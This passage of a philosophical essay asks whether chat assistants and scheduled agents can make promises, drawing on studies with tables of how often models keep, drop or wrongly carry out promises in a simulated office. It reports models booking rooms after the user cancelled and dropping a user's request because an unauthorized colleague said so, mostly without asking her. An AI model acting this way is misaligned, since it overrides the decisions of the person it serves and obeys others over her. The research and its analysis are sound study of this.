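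Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to rate 20,428 explanations that models gave after departing from an announcement. For most models, most of the explanations showed little or no awareness of the departure. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have taken the announcement into account without mentioning it.

On the normative-power view, the models had promised nothing, although the study calls their announcements promises. The researchers chose the announcements for the models, and nobody had accepted them or could release the players from them. The instructions also told the model to maximize its payout. A person who finds a note that reads "You announced that you would contribute five tokens", and knows that she announced no such thing, has no duty to contribute.

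The results show that when a model is told it has announced one action but its instructions favour another, it often doesn't take the announced action. Shi and colleagues think that models would probably also depart from announcements they had made themselves. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't test it.

### Who may release an agent from its promise

A being that can promise must also respond correctly when somebody tries to cancel the promise. If Alice asks an assistant to book a meeting room and it says it will, Alice can call off the booking, but a colleague who merely reads the conversation can't.

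In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated office chat to test whether models respect this difference. In each episode, a team member asked the assistant to do something once a condition was met, and the assistant replied in a fixed form, such as "Will do. Once the agenda is final, I'll book Maple for Friday." Someone then tried to cancel the request, and after more office chatter the condition was met.

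The researchers call the power to release a promise *standing*. For a promise *c* made to a person *y*, the people with standing are:

St(*c*) = {*y*} ∪ {anyone *y* has named to decide} ∪ {anyone the operator's policy authorizes}

The formula doesn't include rank. Alice's manager has standing only if Alice or the policy provides it, but a junior colleague has standing if Alice has asked him to decide while she is away.

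An agent can make the mistake of dropping a promise because someone without standing to cancel it said to, or of carrying it out after someone with standing has cancelled it. In some episodes, Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all. A careful agent should ignore the colleague in that case too. The table shows how often six models made each mistake when the operator's policy didn't specify who may cancel. The last column shows how often they dropped a promise that nobody had cancelled, which helps distinguish forgetting a promise from obeying an instruction to drop it.

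| Model | Carried out a cancelled promise | Dropped a promise on the word of someone without standing | Obeyed a colleague's "go ahead after all" | Dropped a promise nobody cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 18% | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 19% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 61% | 67% | 64% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 64% | 72% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 58% | 72% | 36% |
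| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 28% | 8% | 17% |

Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma often acknowledged Alice's cancellation ("Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday.") but booked the room a few messages later, having lost track of whether they still owed the booking. The larger Qwen model and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely or never did this, but they deferred to whoever spoke to them directly. When a colleague told them to drop Alice's request, they dropped it in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively, mostly without asking anyone.

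Wei and colleagues then supplied the missing information one piece at a time. Telling the models in one sentence that a promise belongs to the person who received it reduced the larger Qwen model's unauthorized releases from 64% to 37% and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 28% to 7%. It hardly affected how often the smaller models carried out cancelled promises. Some models did this more often when they were reminded on every turn whom they owed. Gemma's rate rose from 53% to 74%, apparently because the reminder still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. A reminder that also recorded the cancellation lowered Gemma's rate to 32%.

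A ledger that the agent kept for itself worked even better, reducing this error from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 53% to 4% for Gemma. But without a rule about who may cancel, the models recorded unauthorized cancellations in the ledger as valid in 42% to 85% of runs, and then acted on them. Adding a paragraph of policy to the ledger corrected much of this. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of episodes correctly with both the ledger and the policy, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

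The two mistakes correspond to different parts of promising. The argument from guidance is about keeping one's conduct in line with what one still owes, and an agent that books the cancelled room fails to do this. An agent that drops Alice's request because a colleague told it to may be guided well by what it has read, but it doesn't recognize that only Alice could cancel the promise. The larger models could apply that rule once they had it, as a new employee can.

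Wei and colleagues wrote the assistant's promise themselves, so the study shows how models treat a promise that the record attributes to them but doesn't test whether models can make one.

### Plain chat, chat with memory and the scheduled agent

In plain chat, an assistant's promise on Monday to send the budget at nine on Friday fails the test of guidance completely, because nothing it said on Monday can make any difference when Friday comes. An accountant who promises to send a file that somebody has already deleted is in a better position, since she can usually send files and can tell the client what went wrong. The user may still take the assistant's sentence as a promise, and on Cousens's view that might be enough to make it one.

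A promise to cut the totals by 5% once the user pastes in the travel figures works much better, because her message starts the model while the promise is still in the conversation. If she later releases the assistant by writing "Leave the totals alone after all", that message also stays in the conversation, and a capable model can comply. If she pastes in the figures with a colleague's note that asks for 10%, the model can mention what it told her and ask which cut she wants. Its past undertaking then guides its later conduct, so there is a respectable case that plain chat allows small promises within a conversation.

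A sceptic can object that the model would treat the sentence the same way if a developer had inserted it. It would then honour promises it never made. But a gullible person who honours forged promises can still make real ones. To deny that the assistant promised, the sceptic has to show that it didn't undertake anything when it was the one that produced the sentence. The evidence on planning within a single response doesn't settle whether it did.

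Memory lets a language model make promises that fall due when the user returns, such as "Next time we work on a budget, I'll use the new travel rates," but not a promise to deliver something on Friday at nine. Much depends on what the model's saved note contains. "The user expects the budget on Friday" records only a fact about her, while "I promised her the budget by Friday at nine, and she hasn't released me" records an obligation, which a session on Friday afternoon could respond to by apologizing and finishing the work.

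This assistant then resembles the forgetful accountant whose client has to phone. The comparison is the best argument in the assistant's favour. But unlike the accountant, the assistant can't set an alarm, so it is in no position to promise anything that falls due at a fixed time.

The scheduled agent can do what the accountant does with her alarm, and it can also record whether the user has cancelled. Suppose it finds on Thursday that the work will take longer than planned, and asks the user for more time instead of deciding for itself that noon will do. It is then treating the decision as hers, and Owens thinks a promise gives her that authority. If the test is whether a past undertaking guides the agent, an agent that did this reliably would pass.

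The best case against the agent is that all of this could be obedience. It follows the text in its files, and it respects the user's authority because the operator's policy tells it to. If the operator changed the policy to let the user's manager cancel the user's requests, the agent would presumably comply. An employee might also have to drop a job on her manager's orders, but she could see that the colleague she had promised to do it for now had reason to complain.

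One could also say that the promise belongs to the company that runs the agent, as a clerk's "We'll refund you by Friday" is the bank's promise. The user could then have a claim to her budget without the agent intending or owing anything. But a clerk can also make promises of her own, so this doesn't rule out that the agent has made one.

The most relevant evidence on obedience comes from cases where no policy tells the model who may cancel a promise. In 92% of these cases where a colleague hinted that the request was no longer needed, GPT-6.1 Sol checked with the woman it had made the promise to. It also ignored most attempts to revive a promise she had cancelled. But when the colleague told it not to bother, it usually dropped the promise without asking her.
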